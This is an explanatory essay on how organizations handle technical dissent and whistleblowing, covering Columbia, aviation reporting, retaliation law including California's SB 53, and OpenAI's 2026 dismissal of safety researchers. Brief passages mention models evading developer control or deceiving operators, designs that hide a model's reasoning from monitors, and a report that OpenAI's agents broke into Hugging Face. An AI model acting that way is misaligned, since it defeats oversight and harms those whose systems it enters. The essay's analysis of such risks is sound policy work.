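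A working channel might not have saved the crew. The team's flawed analysis found no threat to the flight, and on 26 January Rocha accepted that conclusion, though he and his colleagues still wanted pictures. Pictures might have been inconclusive. NASA later judged that sending another shuttle, Atlantis, to fetch the crew would have been challenging but feasible if managers had been certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. Page's request for pictures on 17 January left time to reach that certainty, but Rocha's came on the afternoon of the 21st, when almost no time remained.

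Fear was a problem as well as the channel. Members of the team told investigators they had been afraid that peers and managers would ridicule them if they pressed their concerns. But they had already asked for the pictures twice, through White and through Rocha, before most of them had any reason to think the answer was no.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

By then, American aviation had spent more than 25 years running a reporting channel that bypasses employers. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's.

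The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

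At least two analysts read each report, and they can phone the person who sent it for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. The rest goes into a public database. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or anyone else who can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer.

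Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still find that he committed a violation, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. Nor does it cover pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It binds only the FAA, so an employer who finds out about the mistake some other way can still discipline the pilot.

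The system works well for a hazard like the confusing approach to Dulles, which threatens one crew after another until somebody fixes it, but it is of little use against a single pending decision. Suppose a mechanic believes that an aircraft shouldn't fly tomorrow because of a bad repair. The analysts may not read her report until after the flight. Even if they read it in time, they can only send an alert, which the recipients don't have to follow. She will get her stamped slip back, but nobody will tell her what happened to the aircraft. The route passes two of the four tests, because she knows about it and it avoids her boss, but it fails the other two. She needs to reach someone at the airline who can ground the aircraft before the flight.

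### Anonymity and confidentiality

Aviation's reporting system is confidential, which means the recipient knows who sent a report but promises not to tell. In an anonymous system, nobody who handles a report knows who sent it. Anonymity requires less trust, because a recipient who knows the sender's name might be careless or give in to pressure. This is one reason the 2024 letter on AI asked for a verifiably anonymous process.

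The main drawback of anonymity is that it makes follow-up harder. An investigator who receives an anonymous note that reads "the pressure tests on the new valve are wrong" needs to know which tests, what is wrong with them and who else has seen the data. Unless the sender used a system that lets her answer without giving her name, he can't ask her or tell her the result. He may test the wrong valve, find nothing and close the case.

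Anonymity also makes a report less credible. An investigator can't tell whether the author spent ten years designing valves or just overheard a conversation, or whether three anonymous notes came from three people or one. Strong evidence reduces this problem, since a test record can be convincing whoever sent it. But technical dissent often depends on judgment, and people reasonably give more weight to the judgment of someone who knows the equipment.

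In a team of five, anonymity may not hide the sender. Suppose a note questions a test that only five engineers saw. Two of them signed off on the test, one is on leave, and one has defended it in every meeting. That leaves the manager with one suspect. The sender could leave out the details that identify her, but an investigator may need them. A confidential recipient can protect her somewhat better by finding a second source for the same facts or asking his questions during a routine inspection, though he can't hide that an inspection has started.

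### Inquiries that don't prove anyone spoke

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models that last difficulty with three parties. A *principal*, such as a company's head office, wants to intervene when an *agent*, such as a plant manager, misbehaves. It relies on a *monitor*, such as an engineer at the plant, to report him. The manager can't see the engineer's report, but he can see whether head office intervenes, and he threatens to punish her if it does.

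Suppose a manager threatens to punish an engineer for reporting a concern to head office. If head office opens an inquiry only when someone reports, the manager will know from any inquiry that the engineer spoke. If the threat works, the engineer keeps quiet, no inquiry follows, and the manager never has to carry it out. Head office can therefore end up with no reports if its inquiries depend too closely on them.

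The remedy is to start some inquiries without a report, so that the manager can't be sure an inquiry means the engineer reported him. If he punishes her after every inquiry, he will sometimes punish her when she stayed silent as he wanted, and lose her goodwill. That also gives her less reason to stay silent, because silence no longer keeps her safe.

Suppose a company has 100 plants, each with one manager and one engineer who could report him, and 10 engineers send reports in one year. If head office investigates only those 10 plants, all 10 managers know who reported them. If it also investigates a random fifth of the other 90 plants, that adds 18 inquiries. Only 10 of the 28 inquiries, or about 36 percent, then follow a report, so a manager under investigation who blames his engineer will be wrong nearly two times in three.

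If managers' threats frightened every engineer into silence, the original policy would lead to no inquiries, and no manager would have to punish anyone. With random inquiries at a fifth of the plants, 20 managers would face an inquiry anyway. Each would have to either punish an engineer who had kept quiet or show that the threat was empty.

Hiding a source this way means head office has to pay for 18 more inquiries, although some of them may find problems that nobody reported. The inquiries must also look alike, because inspectors who go straight to one valve reveal that somebody told them about it. In the model, head office may also have to leave some reports uninvestigated to make the source even harder to identify. That may be acceptable for petty corruption, but not for a report that a reactor vessel is cracked. Random inquiries also don't help with a decision due tomorrow.

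A related method has raised reporting in practice. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of responses as complaints, whatever the worker had answered, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that she had complained. The researchers knew how many complaints to expect from chance alone, so they could still estimate how common harassment was.

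When asked directly, 1.5 percent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 percent sexual harassment and 9.9 percent threatening behaviour. With the random complaints, reporting rose by 290, 271 and 45 percent, to roughly 6, 7 and 14 percent. Boudreau and colleagues also tried leaving the worker's team out of the record for extra anonymity, but this didn't significantly increase reporting, and it prevented them from calculating figures for each team.

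The experiment is good evidence that people report more when nobody can be sure they complained. It is less clear how well this applies to technical dangers. A company can respond to a high rate of harassment without knowing which complaints are real, for example by retraining supervisors, but it can't respond that way to a survey in which an unknown engineer may or may not have reported a damaged wing.

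The model also assumes a manager who would punish whoever spoke. The Board's account of Columbia doesn't describe Ham threatening anyone over the request for pictures. She tried to find out who wanted them and couldn't, so more secrecy would have made matters worse. Employees need a way to raise concerns without being identified to a manager who might retaliate, but they also need a way to put their name and evidence in front of a manager who is simply mistaken.

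### Noise

If sending a concern is easy, people will send trivial ones. Managers worry that a channel will fill with complaints about the canteen, old grudges and vague unease until its readers stop paying attention. A warning that arrives among 200 other concerns might then get less attention than one an engineer delivers in person.

Reading the messages takes relatively little time. If a company receives 200 a month and someone spends 20 minutes on each, that comes to about 67 hours, less than half of one person's working month. Aviation's system handles far more messages. Examining the plausible reports takes longer. If a tenth of the 200 need a day of an expert's time, that is 20 working days a month from people the company probably needs elsewhere. A company that opens an easy channel without setting aside this time will end up with a backlog, and employees will learn that nobody acts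 on their reports.

Some screening is therefore unavoidable, but a bad screen can do more harm than letting every concern through. NASA's demand for a "mandatory need" kept requests down, but it also required engineers to prove the damage before anyone would look for it, so it was most likely to block the concerns that most needed checking. A better screen is based on what could happen if the sender is right, which decision the concern affects, when that decision becomes irreversible and how easy a first check would be. In Columbia's case, Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt science experiments, a minor disruption compared with the possible loss of the crew.

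Repetition can also help separate serious concerns from trivial ones, if someone keeps a common record. Three requests for pictures of the same wing within five days should have stood out. Hale, Austin and Shack each received one, and when Ham looked for the source, she had no list showing all three.

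## Protection from retaliation

Retaliation is harming someone because they raised a concern. A demotion that follows a complaint is retaliation only if the complaint was a reason for it, and motives are hard to prove. A concern is easier to check when the person who raised it is named, but a resentful manager then knows whom to punish.

### Quiet forms of retaliation

Dismissal is the most noticeable form of retaliation, but US nuclear law also forbids harassment, suspension, demotion and blacklisting, according to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers. The firm's list also includes any other act that would dissuade a reasonable person from speaking up, so an employer can break the law without taking formal action.

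A manager can retaliate against an engineer who dissents by leaving her off the next project, no longer telling her about design reviews or giving her a lukewarm reference. At an AI laboratory, he can also cut the computing time her research needs. Each decision has a plausible innocent explanation, since projects have few places and computing time is scarce. She may suspect retaliation only after several such decisions, when nobody remembers who made the first. Her colleagues may have noticed earlier and decided not to voice their own doubts.

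A confidential channel can prevent retaliation, as can requiring an uninvolved manager to approve the dismissal of anyone who recently raised a concern. Laws mostly offer compensation instead, by letting employees claim back their jobs or lost pay, and lawmakers hope the prospect of such claims will deter employers.

### A legal claim, step by step

*Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, the US nuclear employee-protection law as published by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, shows how a claim works. In a hypothetical case, an inspector working for a contractor at a nuclear plant tells her manager that the crew signed off welds nobody had examined, in breach of nuclear law. Four months later, the contractor dismisses her, citing lateness.

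An employee who claims retaliation first has to show that the law covers her. It covers employees of companies that hold or have applied for a nuclear licence, employees of those companies' contractors and subcontractors, and staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy.

Her disclosure must also be of a kind the law protects. Telling an employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law qualifies, so she didn't need to go to the authorities. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful, testify before Congress, or start or assist official proceedings. It doesn't protect an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from her employer.

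The 180-day deadline for complaining to the Secretary of Labor is manageable for an employee who was dismissed, because it runs from the date of dismissal. It is much harder to meet for someone whose colleagues gradually stopped inviting her to meetings, because she has no clear date to count from.

She must then show that her report was a *contributing factor* in the dismissal. It doesn't have to be the only reason or the main one, so she can succeed even if she really was late. Her evidence might be that the manager complained about her report or started recording her arrival times the day after she made it.

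If she shows this, the burden of proof moves to the contractor, which must show by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a much higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, "more likely than not". The contractor might meet it by showing that it had dismissed three other inspectors who were late just as often and had never reported anything, but it would struggle if it had ignored lateness for years.

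Moving the burden of proof makes sense because the employer has most of the evidence, including personnel files, managers' emails and records of how it treated other people. Congress changed the rules on proof when it amended the law in 1992 (US Department of Labor, *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*).

If the inspector wins, the Secretary must order the contractor to reinstate her with back pay, and may also award compensatory damages. She can also recover her costs, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. The law gives the Secretary 30 days to investigate and 90 days from the complaint to issue an order. If there is no final decision after a year, and she didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can start again in federal court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also claims the power to penalize an employer for retaliation without waiting for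 the Labor Department, according to the US Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*.

Even on this timetable, the order would come long after a start-up planned for next week. She would also return to work for the people who dismissed her, and they could still leave her off projects.

### Dangers that break no law

The inspector could name a rule that the crew had broken. If she had instead thought that an approved weld design was dangerous, although the plant had followed every regulation, the clause on alleged violations would not clearly cover her. A broader clause covers helping with actions "to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear statutes, but she would have to persuade a judge that it applied to a remark to her manager.

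Nuclear regulation is detailed enough that an engineer can often tie a hazard to a requirement. AI developers are subject to far fewer requirements, so a tester who believes that a new model could deceive its operators may be reporting a danger that no law addresses. California's general whistleblower law would not protect her in that case, because it covers only reports of violations. New York's also covers reports of significant dangers to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

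SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety signed in September 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Breaking the published framework is now illegal, and any employee who reports a breach to the authorities is protected. This partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described for companies that breach their own safety policies.

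SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that involve no violation, but only if they come from *covered employees*. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. The institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, though a court might read the definition more narrowly. Contractors don't qualify, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

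A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

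The threshold leaves an honest employee unsure whether the law protects her. A tester might think that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and that an attack might injure between 20 and 200 people. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard gives her some room for error, but she would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on it. If she thinks instead that human hackers could direct the model to shut down a hospital network, the law doesn't treat this as a catastrophic risk, however many patients might die.

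A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports, give the reporter monthly updates on the investigation, and send officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses. They must also notify staff of their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

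This channel is better than most hotlines because the reporter hears what happened to the report, and managers can't easily keep it from the board. But a quarterly summary may reach directors after the model is on sale, and these duties don't require them to delay the sale.

An employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry can therefore report it properly, lose her anonymity through a colleague's mistake and, the institute warns, have no claim under SB 53 if her manager punishes her.

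Critics say the law's protections are weak. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that lawmakers weakened them before the governor signed the bill, and cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. The institute is less critical of the remedies because existing California labour law fills part of the gap by moving the burden of proof to the employer and letting a court order the employer to stop retaliating.

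The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee can claim damages. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* also lets a court award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

### European rules and the American bill

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation for a report. SB 53 doesn't cover relatives, and the institute thinks this could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

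The directive makes retaliation easier to prove than American nuclear law does. Once a person shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the authorities presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. She doesn't need separate evidence that her report contributed to the harm. Her report must still concern a breach, which the directive defines to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with such a risk may be a breach.

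The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal the technology, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, even if that failure is legal. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

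| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Which concerns count |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear law | Employees of licence holders, applicants, contractors and the federal nuclear agencies | Alleged violations of nuclear law |
| California's SB 53 | All employees for violations; covered employees for catastrophic risks | Violations of law, or dangers above a high threshold |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors and affected relatives | Breaches of the Act |
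| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations, security weaknesses and failures to respond to specific dangers |

Of the four, the bill would do most for a contractor who sees a danger that breaks no rule. Another federal proposal might remove some protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a package that would replace state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, with federal rules on published risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews. If Congress passed these rules without employee protections, Californians could lose some of the rights they gained in 2025, depending on how the final text treated state employment law.

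### Contracts that buy silence

Employees may also have signed contracts that limit what they can say. A *confidentiality* clause forbids them to reveal the company's private information, and a *non-disparagement* clause forbids them to criticize the company, even when the criticism relies only on public facts. Equity terms can make both clauses far more powerful, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar rights, which an employee may lose if she criticizes the company.

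In 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned, if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers of the open letter that year, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million to stay free to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law had offered him little help, and someone whose case attracted no journalists would have had less leverage.

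Such an agreement can deter criticism even if the company never enforces it. A former employee who wants to say that a safety test was inadequate has to weigh a small chance of changing anything against the possible loss of her savings. She may also not know whether a court would uphold the clause, and finding out would be riskier than staying silent.

After whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements, senators demanded an explanation from the company. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* notes that such agreements can keep employees from telling regulators what they know. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect. Withdrawing a clause doesn't help much if former employees never hear about it or don't believe it.

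SB 53 now bars developers from using a contract to stop covered employees from making the reports the law protects. It doesn't give those employees a general right to criticize their employer in public, which Kokotajlo wanted to keep.

Research supports the idea that people report less when they have more to lose. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator when American states increased unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The study covered ordinary workplaces, and a few extra weeks' income is far less than $2 million in shares. It supports the claim that the cost of retaliation matters, but it is weaker evidence of how much that cost matters at an AI laboratory.

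### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers believed it had punished them for raising safety concerns and working closely with outsiders.

The technical dispute concerned a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which researchers can check for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes discussions in the summer of 2026 about new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.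 Balesni linked to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that, after OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt was helping METR read the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

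On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers and others to meetings. It asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

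OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies, not for speaking out. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages highly critical debate about safety and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation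 group.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said board members and top executives knew about their contacts with outsiders, and that they denied being the source of the leak about Astra. Greenblatt also denied leaking confidential information to the site.

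Each of the three reported being given a different reason. Korbak said someone told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had written or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself.

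The two sides were closer on the technical question. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also promised to continue working with outside assessors. Wang replied that she would wait to see "how that pans out".

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November, but individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, reports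 that all three former researchers said the terms fell short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The post welcomes the agreements but shares this criticism.

The same question arose earlier at OpenAI, which dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denied the discrimination. Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger whistleblower laws, observe that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. It would be just as hard for an outsider to rule retaliation out.

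### What an outsider can conclude

No one disputes that the researchers dismissed in October had raised safety concerns inside OpenAI, that some of them had used an unapproved app to talk to an outsider, or that OpenAI knew about the concerns when it dismissed them. Outside observers can't tell whether the researchers shared anything secret, or whether OpenAI would have kept people who had done the same but never criticized its plans.

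Both accounts leave something unexplained. OpenAI gave the three researchers several different reasons, if their accounts are accurate, and never said publicly which information they had mishandled. If the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email, it is unclear what it objected to in her case. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which may well be true, but they leave an investigator without evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

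A dismissal soon after an objection is only weak evidence of retaliation. An angry manager may well act quickly, but people who work on sensitive safety problems raise concerns often, so almost any dismissal among them will come soon after a concern. These researchers also handled secrets and dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs, so they had more chances than most colleagues to break a rule about information.

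Statistics could help detect retaliation, but they couldn't identify which dismissals were retaliatory. Suppose a laboratory dismisses 5 percent of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, and 200 employees have raised safety concerns. Without retaliation, about 10 of them would be dismissed in a year. If the laboratory dismisses 20, something is probably wrong, and perhaps half of those dismissals were retaliation. The comparison would be misleading if employees who raise concerns differ from others in ways that affect their chance of dismissal, for example by working with more secrets.

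An outsider can judge the dismissals' effect on other employees more easily than the company's motive. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear would be understandable even if the company was right to dismiss all three, because colleagues who don't know which messages led to the dismissals can't be confident that their own are safe.

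Under the nuclear law, the questions would at least be narrower. The researchers would have to show that protected reports contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The obvious comparison would be with the other employees its security team questioned. If several had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.

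SB 53 may not protect the researchers. They were probably covered employees because they worked on safety, and Balesni did take his proposal to a senior executive. But a proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs might not count as a report of a specific danger. Greenblatt and METR are also not on the law's list of protected recipients, so it doesn't cover conversations with them.

### Arrangements that could settle such disputes

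Giving employees written reasons when they are dismissed would help most for the least effort. Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing. A letter that named the policy, the information and the date would give an employee something definite to answer, and would stop an employer from choosing a better reason later. OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects employees as well as the company, but a letter given only to the employee would keep the matter private too.

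Permission to talk to outsiders should be in writing too. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt. A dated record of what he could discuss would be strong evidence of whether he had exceeded that permission. Anthropic set such limits in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind.

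Someone independent also has to see the evidence. An outside investigator could read the messages and the security team's findings in confidence, compare the case with others, and publish a conclusion without revealing how the model works. Without such a review, the laboratory alone decides what the public learns about the case, as Nolan (2026) observes of safety incidents in general in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. A laboratory could ask for a review before dismissing anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. Meanwhile, it could keep that person on full pay but suspend their access to secrets, so that a real leaker couldn't do more damage during the review.

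The investigator would need the power to obtain the documents and a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. Even then, the investigator might find only that a manager had mixed motives. The contributing-factor test is useful in such cases because it doesn't require finding a single true reason.

### Poor performers and leakers

Employers object that strong protection lets bad employees keep their jobs. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a safety concern first, then call the dismissal retaliation. The employer would have to prove its case to a high standard, and some companies would pay to settle even a weak claim.

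This does happen, and no rule can prevent it completely. But an employer that recorded the poor work before the concern arose should usually be able to meet the burden, and treating similar employees alike should make that easier still. The risk falls mainly on managers who keep no records or who tolerate poor work until somebody annoys them. Keeping good records takes effort, and some undeserving claimants will still win. Under a lower standard, more deserving claimants would lose, and their losses would also silence colleagues who were watching.

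The objection about leakers is stronger in AI than in most industries. A few details of a model's design may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a leak could help other companies build the systems that safety researchers are worried about. OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024 after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the reason and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls, but outsiders couldn't check his account either.

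A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who gives its designs to a competitor or a newspaper. The law can allow this without letting companies punish warnings if it protects disclosures to particular recipients who can act on them and keep secrets, as SB 53 does with the attorney general. An employee can then describe the danger in full without making the design public. This depends on the recipients being able to act, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the recipients covered by the law can't act, a worried employee has more reason to go to others, such as a newspaper.

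An employee's warning may be correct even if the employer had good reason to fire them. Under the nuclear law, the regulator may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation claim is under way, and it must not consider a finding that no retaliation occurred when deciding whether the hazard exists. No comparable rule required anyone to examine the OpenAI researchers' argument about hidden reasoning during the dispute over their phones.

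## The right to a hearing and a reasoned answer

Under such a rule, OpenAI could have dismissed the three researchers for breaching policy, but it would still have had to give someone an answer about hidden reasoning. The rule gives a dissenter standing that the decision-maker cannot deny her.

### The parts of standing

Full standing has six parts:

1. Anyone with relevant knowledge may file an objection without a manager's permission.
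2. The organization keeps a written record of it.
3. People who did not make the disputed decision examine it.
4. They have a deadline.
5. The dissenter receives a reply that gives reasons.
6. She can appeal to someone more senior.

Suppose the engineer at the hypothetical chemical plant files her doubt about the relief valve. Without a record, the plant manager can later remember it as a passing remark. If the only examiner is the colleague who approved the valve, he can agree with her only by finding fault with his own work. Without a deadline, the examiner can put off reading her form until after the start-up without ever refusing to look at it. The possibility of an appeal gives him a reason to reply carefully, since his own boss may read the reply.

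The reasoned reply is the easiest part for an organization to fake. If it answers an engineer with "We have full confidence in the valve," she learns the outcome but not why her evidence failed to change it. She could check a reply such as "The supplier tested this batch at 12 bar, and the line never exceeds 9." If the supplier tested a different batch, she can point that out in her appeal.

Permission to speak doesn't oblige anyone to hear an objection or give a reasoned answer. Roger Boisjoly argued for hours against launching Challenger, but nobody had to explain to him why the backup seal would hold, which he had just questioned.

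A veto goes further than standing because it lets its holder stop a decision by refusing consent. An engineer who has only standing can make the plant manager answer her, but he may still open the feed line. A company can therefore grant standing to thousands of employees, since a weak objection takes up only a few examiners' time. If each of those employees had a veto, one mistaken person could keep the plant shut.

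### Objecting to a draft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has two formal procedures for dissent. Before the agency issues a document such as an inspection report, staff who worked on or reviewed the draft sign to show that they concur. An employee who disagrees can file a *non-concurrence* instead.

The NRC's directive (2020) opened its dissent procedure to nearly all employees but not to contractors. An employee should first talk to her supervisor. If that doesn't settle the matter, she explains her reasons on a form. According to *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), managers then have to summarize her concern in their own words, and she checks and signs the summary. This check keeps managers from responding to an objection she didn't make.

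The senior manager above the document's signer approves the outcome. The form accompanies the draft, and the signer reads the form and either signs the document or sends the draft back for more work. If the document is going to the agency's five-member Commission, the form goes with it, but the signer can choose whether the document itself mentions the disagreement.

The examiners are less independent than they could be, because the approver works in the same chain of command as the signer. The draft is usually held until they finish, but the directive allows a document to be signed before the non-concurrence is closed. Managers must adjust the schedule "to the extent possible" and may not hold the employee accountable for the delay.

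### Objecting to a settled position

Once the agency has issued a document, an employee who disagrees with it can file a *differing professional opinion*. She can do so even if she has already lost a non-concurrence on the same point. Contractors may file too. The agency's directive of July 2023 sets out the steps, with a time goal for each:

| Step | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| A program manager checks that the opinion is eligible | 10 |
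| The program manager tries to settle the dispute informally | 10 |
| Officials choose a panel | 10 |
| The panel examines the opinion and reports | 75 |
| A senior official decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The filer must identify the position she disputes, explain what is wrong with it and describe what could happen if the agency keeps it. She may write this during working hours. If she wants to stay anonymous to everyone except a manager, that manager can file on her behalf.

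The panel normally has three members, and the filer can propose names for one seat. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the filer's boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel and the filer agree on a written summary of the issues. The members interview anyone they need to and may consult outside experts. They should ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives.

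An independent panel examines the opinion but only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision, even though the opinion criticizes that office's work. After seeing the panel's report, that official must give written reasons detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. If the panel sided with the filer, an official who rejects its advice must explain why on a record that the agency keeps for 30 years.

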